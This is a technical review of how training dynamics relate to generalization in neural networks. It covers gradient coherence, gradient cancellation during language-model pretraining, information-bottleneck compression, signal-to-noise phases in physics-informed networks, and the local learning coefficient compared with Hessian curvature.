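Tuci and colleagues prove that a lower sharpness dimension gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test performance. They then tracked the sharpness dimension in small fully connected networks that grokked addition modulo 97. In a two-layer network, it correlated with the gap about as well as the trace and sharpness did, or better, and those two measures did worse in one of the configurations. In one run with a three-layer network, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy was improving slowly, fell sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again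 once accuracy reached 100%, while the other measures only declined.

The sharp fall coincided with generalization, so it may mark the jump but does not give advance warning of it. The fall was less clear in some other runs. A direction with zero curvature has a logarithm of zero, so it adds a full unit to the dimension if it is counted before the total turns negative. The result therefore depends heavily on the bulk, which is the hardest part of the spectrum to measure. The theorem also concerns the set of parameters that training explores in the long run, and a network in the middle of grokking has not yet reached that set.

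## Checking gradient agreement during memorization and generalization

In the grokking experiments, curvature did not reliably separate memorizing networks from generalizing ones. Agreement between per-example gradients is more directly related to the difference. A step that lowers the loss on many examples at once must use something they have in common, which new examples may share, while a step that helps only one example does little more than memorize it. Networks that generalize usually show more agreement. But agreement also rises and falls in networks that can only memorize, and it can approach zero simply because the loss has plateaued.

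### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that gradient descent generalizes because it follows the average of the per-example gradients. This average is strongest in directions that many examples share, so the network learns those first. Updates in these directions should generalize well, because removing any single example would hardly change them.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model. In a simplified version, each of four training examples has one feature of its own and one that all four share, and the correct output is always 1. All weights start at zero, and the shared feature's weight grows four times as fast as the others. It ends at 0.8 and the others at 0.2, so a new example with the shared feature gets an output of 0.8. Without a shared feature, the model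 still fits the training data, but its output on a new example is 0. Gradient coherence is 0.625 with the shared feature and 0.25 without it, and it stays constant during training because all the gradients shrink at the same rate.

Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on handwritten digits by shuffling some of the labels. The network eventually fitted every label, but it learned the correctly labelled images faster. When a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled, the correctly labelled images accounted for more of the fall in training loss at first, and the mislabelled ones overtook them after a few steps. This crossover marks a change from learning shared patterns to memorizing, but it doesn't explain the change. The correctly labelled images contribute less once the network has fitted them, because their gradients shrink.

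Experiments that change the gradients give stronger evidence. For each parameter, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme per-example gradients in every batch of 100. With two or more clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of training labels that were correct, so the network largely stopped memorizing the wrong ones. On ImageNet, Chatterjee and Zielinski used a method that needs less computation, taking the median of three small-batch gradients instead of their average. When they replaced half of the images with noise, the median reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 77 to 26 percentage points, and the network learned only the real images. On unmodified ImageNet, the gap shrank only from 47 to 43 points. Gradient directions that few examples share therefore seem necessary for memorizing noise, but suppressing them does little to close the gap on unmodified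 data.

### Coherence on real and random data

Multiplying the coherence of a sample by its size gives the average number of examples that a step on one example helps, counting that example itself. If the gradients are unrelated, this number is 1. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured it on 50,000 images while training a ResNet-50. On real images, it rose from about 1 to about 40 within the first few epochs and returned to about 1 by the end. On images of pure noise, it followed a similar path but usually stayed below 5. Even 40 out of 50,000 is weak agreement, since it corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.0008 between the gradients of two images if all the gradients have the same length.

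The difference between real and random data is less clear in AlexNet, an older image classifier. The number reached 40 even on noise, although it peaked at more than twice that on real images. In the first layer, the gradients for noise images were almost unrelated to each other, but in the upper layers, agreement was similar for noise and real images.

Random labels on real images complicate the hypothesis further. In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, Chatterjee et al. (2020) expected their measure of gradient agreement to be near 1 in this case, because each example should need its own solution, but it reached the hundreds. The networks had evidently found patterns that many images shared, even though the labels made generalization impossible.

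Coherence rises and falls during training with both real and random data, so Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the pattern to optimization. High coherence is therefore not sufficient for generalization, and a peak in coherence does not show when generalization starts. They also prove that higher coherence gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test loss, but the bound is extremely loose at the coherence values they measured. A control run on the same images with shuffled labels would show how much of a peak comes from optimization alone.

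*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) increased the size of the initial weights and found that gradient alignment within classes correlated well with generalization. This comparison changed only the initialization, which gives more support to the link between gradient alignment and generalization.

### Stiffness and confusion

Coherence may fall late in training because a few unfitted examples dominate the average. This is less likely to explain the fall in stiffness that Fort and colleagues observed during overfitting, since cosine stiffness ignores gradient length and stiffness also fell between held-out images. They recommend the sign version for comparing classes and the cosine version for pairs within a class. The within-class curve is more useful for detecting memorization, because if a step on one photograph of a cat no longer helps with other cats, the network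 is probably no longer learning what cats have in common.

Low gradient confusion is a better sign of fast training than of generalization. Sankararaman and colleagues give the example of a simple classifier whose input vectors are all perpendicular. Each SGD step then affects only one example, so nothing slows training down, but learning one example doesn't help with the others. Low confusion is therefore compatible with pure memorization.

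### Gradient agreement during grokking

Direct measurements of gradient agreement across grokking appear to be rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes grokking as a problem in which a network can change its loss on each example independently. This independence would imply low gradient agreement, but the paper treats it as part of the definition. *GrokAlign* (2025) sped up grokking on handwritten digits more than sevenfold by aligning the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs), which is different from gradient agreement between examples. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay in generalization mainly to a mismatch between the parameter regions with low training loss and those with low validation loss.

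Gradients on the training examples become tiny after memorization, so a comparison with held-out examples would be more informative than agreement among the training examples alone. For gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, one small step changes the held-out loss by approximately

−η(G_train·G_test + λθ·G_test),

where θ is the parameter vector and G_train and G_test are the average gradients on the two sets. The first term is the effect of gradient agreement and the second that of weight decay. If the second term dominates when accuracy jumps, the jump comes mainly from weight decay removing the memorized solution, as Nanda and colleagues' analysis suggests. For AdamW, the optimizer's actual step replaces ηG_train.

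Agreement has been easier to observe at the start of learning. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained language models to forecast time series and measured the average cosine between gradients on 32 held-out series. In randomly initialized models, this average stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall. In models pretrained on text, it was high from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. The paper concludes that agreement is a prerequisite for effective learning. But this is almost true by definition, because a small gradient step lowers the average loss in proportion to the average inner product between pairs of gradients.

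### The slowdown in language-model pretraining

The slowdown that Mircea and colleagues studied is the reverse case, in which agreement disappears and progress slows. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters on about 130 billion tokens each, with a constant learning rate after warm-up. After the bend in the loss curve, their fit is approximately

loss at step t = L(T/t)^r,

where T is the step at which the bend occurs, L is the loss there and r is the later rate of improvement. The table gives the results for three of the models. The percentages follow from the fitted slopes.

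| Parameters | Loss at the bend | Fall per doubling of steps, before | Fall per doubling of steps, after | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 14% | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% | 2.80 |

The timing of the bend is less certain than the slowdown itself. When Mircea and colleagues repeated the runs with a gradually decaying learning rate, the fitted bends came about 700 to 1,400 steps earlier. A decay spread over the full 262,144 steps would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1% by then, so the fitted bends probably moved because of changes in the loss curve long afterward.

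To measure how much the changes in loss on single tokens cancel, Mircea and colleagues use

D = 1 − |ΣΔℓᵢ| / Σ|Δℓᵢ|,

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i. D is 0 if the loss falls on every token and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. It equals one minus the uncancelled share, whose tenfold fall accounts for most of the slowdown. They call this near-complete cancellation zero-sum learning.

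Mircea and colleagues then applied the same formula to the gradients, one parameter at a time. Computing exact per-token gradients takes a separate backward pass for each token, so the team mostly used an approximation that needs less compute. In models of up to 144 million parameters, both the exact and approximate gradients approached complete cancellation during the slowdown. After the bend, gradients also predicted the changes in token loss well. When the team separated the effect of opposing gradients from that of the update's direction, opposing gradients explained most of the cancellation.

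D can be high even when gradients are not systematically opposed. If the gradients of N tokens have random, unrelated signs, about 1/√N of their total size remains after averaging, so D is about 0.99 with 10,000 tokens. This may partly explain why Mircea and colleagues found high gradient cancellation even at the start of training.

It is also hard to establish whether cancellation increases before improvement slows. In the main experiments, they saved checkpoints only at powers of two, so there were none between steps 4,096 and 8,192, where all six bends fall. In earlier experiments with more frequent checkpoints, cancellation increased before the slowdown, but this result depends on the interval used to measure the change in loss. When measured over single steps, cancellation on held-out tokens was close to its maximum well before the bend, while the model was still improving quickly over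 longer periods. Small consistent gains can add up over many steps even if most of the change in each step cancels. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) similarly warns that agreement across steps can differ from agreement across examples.

Gradient cancellation averaged over all parameters was higher in the larger models, even though their improvement slowed less. Mircea and colleagues suggest that larger models have more parameters on which the gradients from different tokens still agree. Most of the larger models' advantage in loss at the bend was already present at step 32, so less cancellation can explain only their faster improvement afterwards.

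Changing the optimizer changed the slowdown and the cancellation together. In a 144-million-parameter model trained with different software and data, the loss curve bent at step 5,650 with AdamW and at step 1,569 with Muon. Cancellation also rose earlier with Muon, though that run later became unstable. With AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam with a longer memory of past gradients, the bend came at about the same step as with AdamW, but the loss then fell faster and cancellation was usually lower. Changing the batch size or sequence length had no visible effect on cancellation.

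Some evidence suggests that models learn differently after the slowdown. At equal loss, OLMo 1B checkpoints from after the slowdown typically did better on downstream tasks than OLMo 7B checkpoints from before or during it. However, the 1B model had also trained for longer by then, so the slowdown may not be the reason.

### Opposition or a small average gradient

Opposing gradients may cause the slowdown, or they may just remain after the model has learned the easy patterns. Suppose a phrase is followed by "tea" 60% of the time and by "coffee" otherwise. If the model gives "tea" probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "tea" is p − 1 when "tea" follows and p when "coffee" does.

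At p = 0.3, the derivatives are −0.7 and 0.3. Their average is −0.3 and their average size is 0.54, so D is 0.44. At p = 0.6, the derivatives are −0.4 and 0.6. Their average is zero, so D is 1, but their average size is still 0.48. The model has nothing more to learn from this phrase, and the gradients oppose each other only because the next word varies. Mircea and colleagues also found that cancellation increased greatly while the size of the changes decreased much less.

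Coherence has the same ambiguity. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that it is zero by definition when the average gradient vanishes. In their linear example, coherence stays at 0.625 because the model can fit every training example perfectly. A language model cannot fit its data perfectly because the same text can continue in different ways.

Unpredictable text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 14-million-parameter model slowed down at a loss of 4.05, while the 472-million-parameter model reached 2.80 on the same kind of text, which means much of the smaller model's remaining loss was avoidable. The bend is also too abrupt for a power law that simply levels off at a fixed minimum loss. In the smallest model's fit, about three quarters of the change in slope happens while the step count roughly doubles. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would need the step count to grow about 3,000-fold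 for the same share of its change.

Plotting the two components of the noise scale separately would show whether the average gradient has shrunk, but not whether the remaining conflict between gradients is avoidable. To test that, researchers could group tokens by context, for example by the two preceding tokens, and calculate the average gradient of each group. If the group averages are close to zero, the model has learned what it can from these contexts, and the conflict is a by-product of that. If the averages are large but cancel one another, the model could improve on each group separately, but the groups require conflicting changes to shared parameters.

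Small groups would have nonzero average gradients by chance. Splitting each group in half and taking the inner product of the two halves' average gradients removes this bias. If the groups conflict, reducing the conflict should delay or weaken the slowdown.

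## Checking gradient signal-to-noise and the claim of two phases

A shrinking average gradient also explains much of an older, better-known claim about gradient agreement. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) divided training into two phases. At first, they argued, gradients from different batches mostly agree, and the network fits its labels. Later, differences between batches dominate, and this noise slowly removes information about the input from the hidden layers. They believed this second phase largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. If so, a simple gradient statistic would mark a change in what a network represents. Later experiments confirmed that the statistic falls, but did not confirm a connection between its fall and the hidden layers.

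### Information in a layer

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a layer's activations T, it is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the input beforehand and H(X|T) is what remains once the activations are known. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs, each equally likely, so H(X) is 12 bits. A layer that responds differently to every pattern has 12 bits of information about the input. A layer with only two responses, one for each of two equally common labels, has 1 bit, but that is enough to predict the label.

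The information plane is a plot in which each layer is a point, with the layer's information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis. During training, fitting moves the point up and compression moves it left.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 small, fully connected networks whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The networks used the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers gained information about the labels for a few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

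The gradients changed at around epoch 350, just as the layers began to lose information about the input. Before then, in what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the drift phase, the average gradient was much larger than its fluctuations between batches. Afterwards, in the diffusion phase, it was much smaller. They argued that noise then spreads the weights as randomly as a low training error allows, which erases unnecessary detail about the input. Even in these experiments, this compression was not always useful, because with only 5% of the patterns for training it also removed information about the labels.

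### A regression in which the ratio collapses

The signal-to-noise ratio in this claim is the length of the mean gradient divided by the length of its standard deviation across batches. For random batches of B examples, it equals √(B / noise scale), so it contains the same information as the noise scale and gradient coherence.

The ratio can collapse in a model that has nothing to compress. Suppose that a model predicts wx, where w is its only parameter and the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each label y is 5x plus a random error e with standard deviation 1. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient on one example is

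(w − 5) − xe.

Over a large data set, the errors average out, so the mean gradient is w − 5, while the standard deviation across examples stays at 1. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap between w and 5 each step. If w starts at 1, the signal-to-noise ratio for single examples falls from 4 to 0.02 in 50 steps, and the noise scale rises from 0.06 to about 2,400.

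The two possible outputs, w and −w, distinguish the two inputs at every step, so the output always has 1 bit of information about x. The outputs move further apart as w grows. As in the tea and coffee example, the ratio falls only because the average gradient goes to zero while the individual gradients don't. Without the label errors, all the gradients would be identical and the ratio would not fall.

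The step at which the ratio collapses also depends on the batch size. The ratio drops below 1 at step 14 for single examples and at step 36 for batches of 100, whose gradients fluctuate a tenth as much. The parameter follows the same path in both cases, so a ratio of 1 is not a natural boundary between phases of learning.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves expected the gradient signal-to-noise ratio to fall whenever the training error levels off. Their more important claim is that the noise then compresses the hidden layers, and this needs separate evidence.

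### Compression without noise

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original result with tanh, then changed the activation function to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, even with another method of estimating information.

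A single neuron with output tanh(wx), where x is now normally distributed with standard deviation 1, shows why. With 30 bins, the measured information is 4.9 bits at w = 1, 2.0 bits at w = 10 and barely more than 1 bit at w = 100, because almost all outputs end up in the first or last bin. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network compresses by this measure as its neurons saturate. With ReLU, half of the inputs give an output of zero, but the other outputs spread over more bins as the weights grow.

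Saxe and colleagues also tested whether noise causes the compression, and found that their tanh networks compressed about as much with noise-free, full-batch gradient descent as with SGD. They also pointed out a gap in the theoretical argument, since noise could make the final weights vary widely between training runs without making any one trained network lose information about its inputs.

The signal-to-noise ratio also fell in their ReLU networks and in a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, which could not compress because its first weight grew. The ratio fell in the linear network even under full-batch training. The ratio can therefore fall without compression, and compression can also occur without noisy updates.

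Compression was not reliably linked to generalization either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted, and some linear networks generalized well without compressing. Saxe and colleagues found a more limited kind of compression in a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was fitting the relevant ones, not in a later phase. The layer's total information about the input did not fall.

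### What the bins measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* why the measured information changes during training. A tanh network without internal noise almost never gives two different inputs exactly the same activations. The true mutual information between inputs and activations is therefore infinite if the inputs are continuous, and for the 4,096 patterns it is 12 bits whatever the network has learned. The decline in the original plots must come from the binning used to estimate the information.

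Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron to make the information finite and variable, and developed an estimator with proven error bounds. Information about the input fell when the activations for examples of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them indistinguishable. The binned measure followed the same clustering in ordinary networks. So the original experiments had detected a real change in the activations, but not a loss of information.

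Clustering is not necessary for generalization on this task. When Goldfeld and colleagues regularized the weights to keep neurons from saturating, the tight clusters and almost all of the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the regularization, and the test loss no longer rose late in training. The regularization could also have helped in some other way.

Their results also qualify those of Saxe and colleagues, because they show that compression can occur without saturation. A linear network compressed when it projected its inputs into a few clusters, and so did a small network with leaky ReLU, which doesn't saturate. With more added noise, clusters could form with very little compression, because the noise had already made the examples within each cluster hard to tell apart. Measuring the distances between activations within and between classes is therefore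 a safer way to find when a representation changes than relying on one estimate of information.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the theory first replied, during public peer review, that Saxe and colleagues had not estimated mutual information correctly, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) later gave this reply some support in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. Using estimators that adapt to the range of the activations, they found compression in networks without saturating activation functions. However, the amount of compression varied greatly with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization.

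Measured compression depends on how much noise the analyst assumes or how wide the bins are, so a better estimator cannot resolve the whole dispute. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each neuron's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. In a linear network, halving the first layer's weights and doubling the second's leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the hidden layer's measured information if the assumed noise stays the same. Two networks that generalize identically can therefore show different amounts of compression.

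Other results also conflict. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, calls the findings on compression in supervised learning inconsistent. The positive findings are evidence that some networks compress, but they don't show that a falling signal-to-noise ratio causes the compression.

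### A test with finite information

Binary activations avoid the problem of infinite information, because a layer of ten neurons that are either on or off has only 1,024 possible states. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 binary networks on the original 12-input task and three image datasets. They mainly analyzed layers of up to ten neurons, because wider layers can have so many states that almost every one of the 10,000 test images produces its own. The estimate then stays near 13.3 bits whatever the network does.

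Most of the networks compressed, with information about the input typically ending at least 25% below its peak. The relationship between compression and performance depended on the task and architecture. Across different strengths of weight decay, the rank correlation between accuracy and a layer's final information about the input ranged from −0.76 in one architecture for handwritten digits to 0.86 in another for images of clothing. A negative value means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can compress either by discarding irrelevant detail or by losing information it needs, so compression alone is a poor sign of successful learning.

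The timing did not always match the two phases either. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, information about the input was highest at the first epoch. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, most of the compression came early, before information about the labels had risen much. Their summary measure counts any final value below the maximum as compression, so finding compression often is not evidence for a separate second phase. They also did not compare compression with the gradients.

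### Three phases in physics-informed networks

Researchers who use neural networks to solve differential equations have revived the signal-to-noise ratio for a different purpose. A physics-informed neural network takes a position or time as input and predicts a quantity such as the speed of a fluid. Its loss is based on how much the prediction violates the equation, called the residual, at many sample points.

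Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in PINNs*, trained physics-informed neural networks on several standard equations and on fluid flow in a mouse brain. The signal-to-noise ratio fell at first, as in the earlier studies, but later jumped and levelled off. Test error usually fell fastest after the jump. They call this third phase diffusion equilibrium. The name is misleading because they used full-batch Adam, whose updates contain no sampling noise. The noise in their ratio is the variation in the gradient between groups of sample points, measured at the same parameters.

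The jump is more informative than the initial fall, because a shrinking average gradient cannot produce it. In one equation, the disagreement between groups dropped suddenly while the average gradient fell more gradually. The regression example suggests why this can happen here. An exact solution has zero residual at every point, so no label errors make the gradients differ near the end of training. After correcting for batch size, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues found a ratio just below 1 during the third phase in all four main problems.

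They also tested a method that gives more weight to points whose residuals stay large. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of materials, the network reached a test error of 10% after 10,000 iterations instead of 100,000, and the jump came earlier. The method changes the loss itself, so this result doesn't show that greater gradient agreement caused the improvement. Adam may also contribute to the jump, since the ratio closely followed a similar one calculated from Adam's running averages. Repeating the runs with another optimizer would help show whether it does.

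Compression again did not predict performance. The weights grew quickly at the jump and saturated the tanh neurons. On the Allen–Cahn equation, however, the ordinary network compressed more than the reweighted one and generalized worse. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues therefore treat compression as a consequence of the aligned gradients rather than a requirement for generalization.

Other researchers have since reported the three phases in more settings. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) found them in networks that learn their activation functions. *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) describes them in ordinary function fitting and in networks that learn to solve families of equations, and notes that the ratio falls again once the average gradient becomes small. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed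 Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), the best models enter the third phase earliest. But entering it earlier may only mean faster learning, as with the noise scale, so comparing models at equal test error would be more informative.

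## Comparing curvature, Hessian rank and degeneracy at known stages

Sharpness and the Hessian trace depend mostly on a few steep directions. A network can also gain or lose directions in which the loss barely changes. Having such directions is called degeneracy, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures it. Researchers tracked the LLC and Hessian statistics in two small transformers and found that the LLC divided training into stages more clearly than curvature did. But they had also used the LLC to place the stage boundaries, so the comparison favored the LLC.

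### Volume and curvature

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Take a small region around a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the LLC. A lower LLC means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so there are more ways to change the parameters without raising the loss much. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. The LLC is then the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

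For the loss x², the values of x with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so the LLC is 1/2. For 100x², the interval has length 0.2√ε. The sharpness is 200 instead of 2, but only the constant c changes, and the LLC is still 1/2. Measuring x in units ten times smaller would turn 100x² into x². Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, cite it as an advantage of the LLC that, unlike curvature, it does not depend on how one writes the parameters.

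In the region where the loss x² + y⁴ is below ε, the range of x shrinks like ε^(1/2) and the range of y like ε^(1/4), so the area shrinks like ε^(3/4) and the LLC is 3/4. The Hessian at the minimum has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its rank is 1. The loss x², which does not depend on y, has the same Hessian there.

Every second derivative of the loss x²y² is zero at the origin. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area with a loss below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. The loss is zero along the whole x axis. At a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the sharpness is 2a² and the Hessian rank is 1, but the LLC is still 1/2. A network moving along a line of minima like this could therefore change in sharpness, and even in rank, while its loss and LLC stay the same.

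| Loss | Sharpness at the origin | Hessian rank | Half the rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 100x² | 200 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Hoogland and colleagues point out that no Hessian statistic can distinguish x⁴ + y⁴ from x²y⁴ at the origin, although the first has twice the LLC of the second.

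### Why half the rank is a lower bound

In every row of the table, the LLC is at least half the rank of the Hessian, and this holds at any minimum. If the Hessian has rank r, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of r squares plus a function of the remaining coordinates. The LLC of the loss is then the sum of the LLCs of these two parts. The squares contribute r/2, and the remaining function contributes at least zero.

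The bound can be very loose. Near a minimum, the remaining function grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, so each of that function's coordinates contributes at most 1/4. If a network with three million parameters has a Hessian of rank 10,000, its LLC could be anywhere from 5,000 to about 750,000.

Hessian rank is still a natural measure of complexity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses it as an effective dimension because the rank counts the directions in which the loss can change substantially near a minimum.

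### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Researchers cannot measure volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Instead, they perturb the parameters at random, in a way that favours low losses, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The perturbed parameters w follow a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the checkpoint, n is the number of examples, β controls how strongly the sampling avoids high losses, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

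LLC ≈ nβ × (average L(w) − L(w*)).

The usual sampling method, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, takes mini-batch gradient steps with this pull and adds random noise at each one.

Without the pull, the average rise in a loss of the form ax² is 1/(2nβ) for any a, so the estimate is 1/2 as it should be. For x⁴, it is 1/4. The pull changes this. A direction with Hessian eigenvalue h then contributes

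½ × h / (h + γ/(nβ)).

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) used nβ = 30 and γ = 200 for a language model. With these settings, the estimated LLC would be 0.12 for a loss of x² and 0.48 for 100x², although the true LLC is 1/2 for both. The estimate therefore depends on curvature and can rise just because flat directions have become steeper.

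The gradient can also affect the estimate. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one, so the sampling drifts downhill to lower losses. In otherwise flat directions, this lowers the estimate by (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is 4.5 for a gradient g of length 1 at the same settings. A stronger pull reduces this error but also further reduces how much flat directions contribute to the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they call the reason an open problem.

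Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their LLC estimates for transformers are accurate, because the true values are unknown, but they expect the estimates to rank attention heads correctly. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of networks whose true LLC can be calculated from a formula. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the region around the checkpoint can lower the true LLC but never raise it, because the most degenerate point in the region determines the value.

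### The regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with curvature in a transformer of about 50,000 parameters. Each input contains example pairs (x, y) from a random linear function, and the network has to predict y for the next x. Plateaus in the LLC divided training into five stages:

| Steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | The best prediction that ignores the examples |
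| 1,000–40,000 | To use the examples in its input |
| 40,000–126,000 | Better predictions on typical inputs, worse ones on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000–320,000 | More of the same, while weights in earlier normalization layers also began to collapse |
| After 320,000 | No significant change found |

The Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues, measured on a batch of 1,024 samples, showed only one of the four boundaries. Early in the second stage, curvature and the LLC rose together, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of the third stage, until curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000.

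This is good evidence that curvature and the LLC measure different things, but weaker evidence that the LLC is better at detecting transitions. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, so neither measure is needed to find them. Changes in the network's behaviour are weaker evidence for the two later boundaries, because the third and fourth stages involve similar changes and the fifth has no known change. The fall in curvature from step 20,000 could also reflect a real change in the network. Near the end of the second stage, the network's token embeddings began to collapse into fewer dimensions and several attention heads stopped responding to the input. Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether these changes explain the fall in curvature.

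### The language model

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had described. They estimated the Hessian trace with Hutchinson's method, using 100 text samples and 50 random vectors. The results agreed more closely than they had in the regression transformer.

| Boundary | Behaviour and attention | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
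| Step 900 | Predictions from the current token alone are near their best | Shows the boundary |
| Step 6,500 | Common three- and four-token sequences have been learned; some heads already look one token back | Does not separate the stages |
| Step 8,500 | Induction heads begin to form | Shows the boundary |
| Step 17,000 | Induction heads have formed | Keeps rising, while the LLC mostly levels off |

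The trace therefore changed when induction heads began to form, an event dated independently using attention scores. It did not show the boundary at step 6,500, which is harder to date from behaviour because the heads involved had begun to change earlier.

The continued rise after step 17,000 is harder to interpret. No known change in behaviour accompanies it, although at least one attention head still changed how it interacted with others. The Adam optimizer could also have caused the rise, but neither study measured preconditioned sharpness to check.

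Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the trace and the LLC is meaningful because the estimates use different information. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, and the LLC uses gradients at many points around it, so they are unlikely to share estimation errors. But both depend on the Hessian's eigenvalues when the LLC estimate includes a strong pull toward that point. Their agreement is good evidence that the loss landscape changed, but weaker evidence that curvature and degeneracy changed separately.

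The trace of the Fisher information matrix followed a similar but noisier curve. Wang and colleagues calculated it by applying the same method to text generated by the model, and attributed the noise to generating new text at each checkpoint. But they also used only 30 samples and 5 random vectors. Using a tenth as many vectors makes the error from the random vectors about three times larger, so the test does not show that the Fisher trace is inherently noisier.

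### Estimating the Hessian's rank

In a real network, few eigenvalues of the Hessian H are exactly zero, so researchers count those above a threshold. Wang and colleagues did this without computing the eigenvalues individually. They chose a polynomial p that is close to 0 below the threshold and close to 1 above it. p(H) has the same eigenvectors as H, but each eigenvalue h becomes p(h). The trace of p(H) is the sum of these new eigenvalues, so it approximately equals the number of eigenvalues of H above the threshold. Multiplying p(H) by a vector requires only repeated Hessian-vector products.

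They used a polynomial of degree 100, three text samples and a single random vector, and tried two ways of setting the threshold:

- A fixed threshold of 500, with the polynomial covering eigenvalues from −1,000 to 6,000. The largest eigenvalue during training was about 5,000.
- An adaptive threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint.

The fixed estimate somewhat resembled the Hessian trace but barely changed early in training. The adaptive one had no clear interpretation. Wang and colleagues considered both results inconclusive.

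Both thresholds are far too high to measure rank in the mathematical sense. With a threshold of 500, the method counts only directions with at least a tenth of the maximum curvature, which are outliers. Another problem is that the adaptive threshold changes with sharpness. If the largest eigenvalue doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the others stay the same, the threshold rises from 70 to 140, and the method stops counting the eigenvalues between 70 and 140.

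Errors near zero could be even larger. If the polynomial equals 0.001 instead of 0 at most of the model's three million eigenvalues, it adds about 3,000 to the count. This may be why both estimates changed little in proportion to their size.

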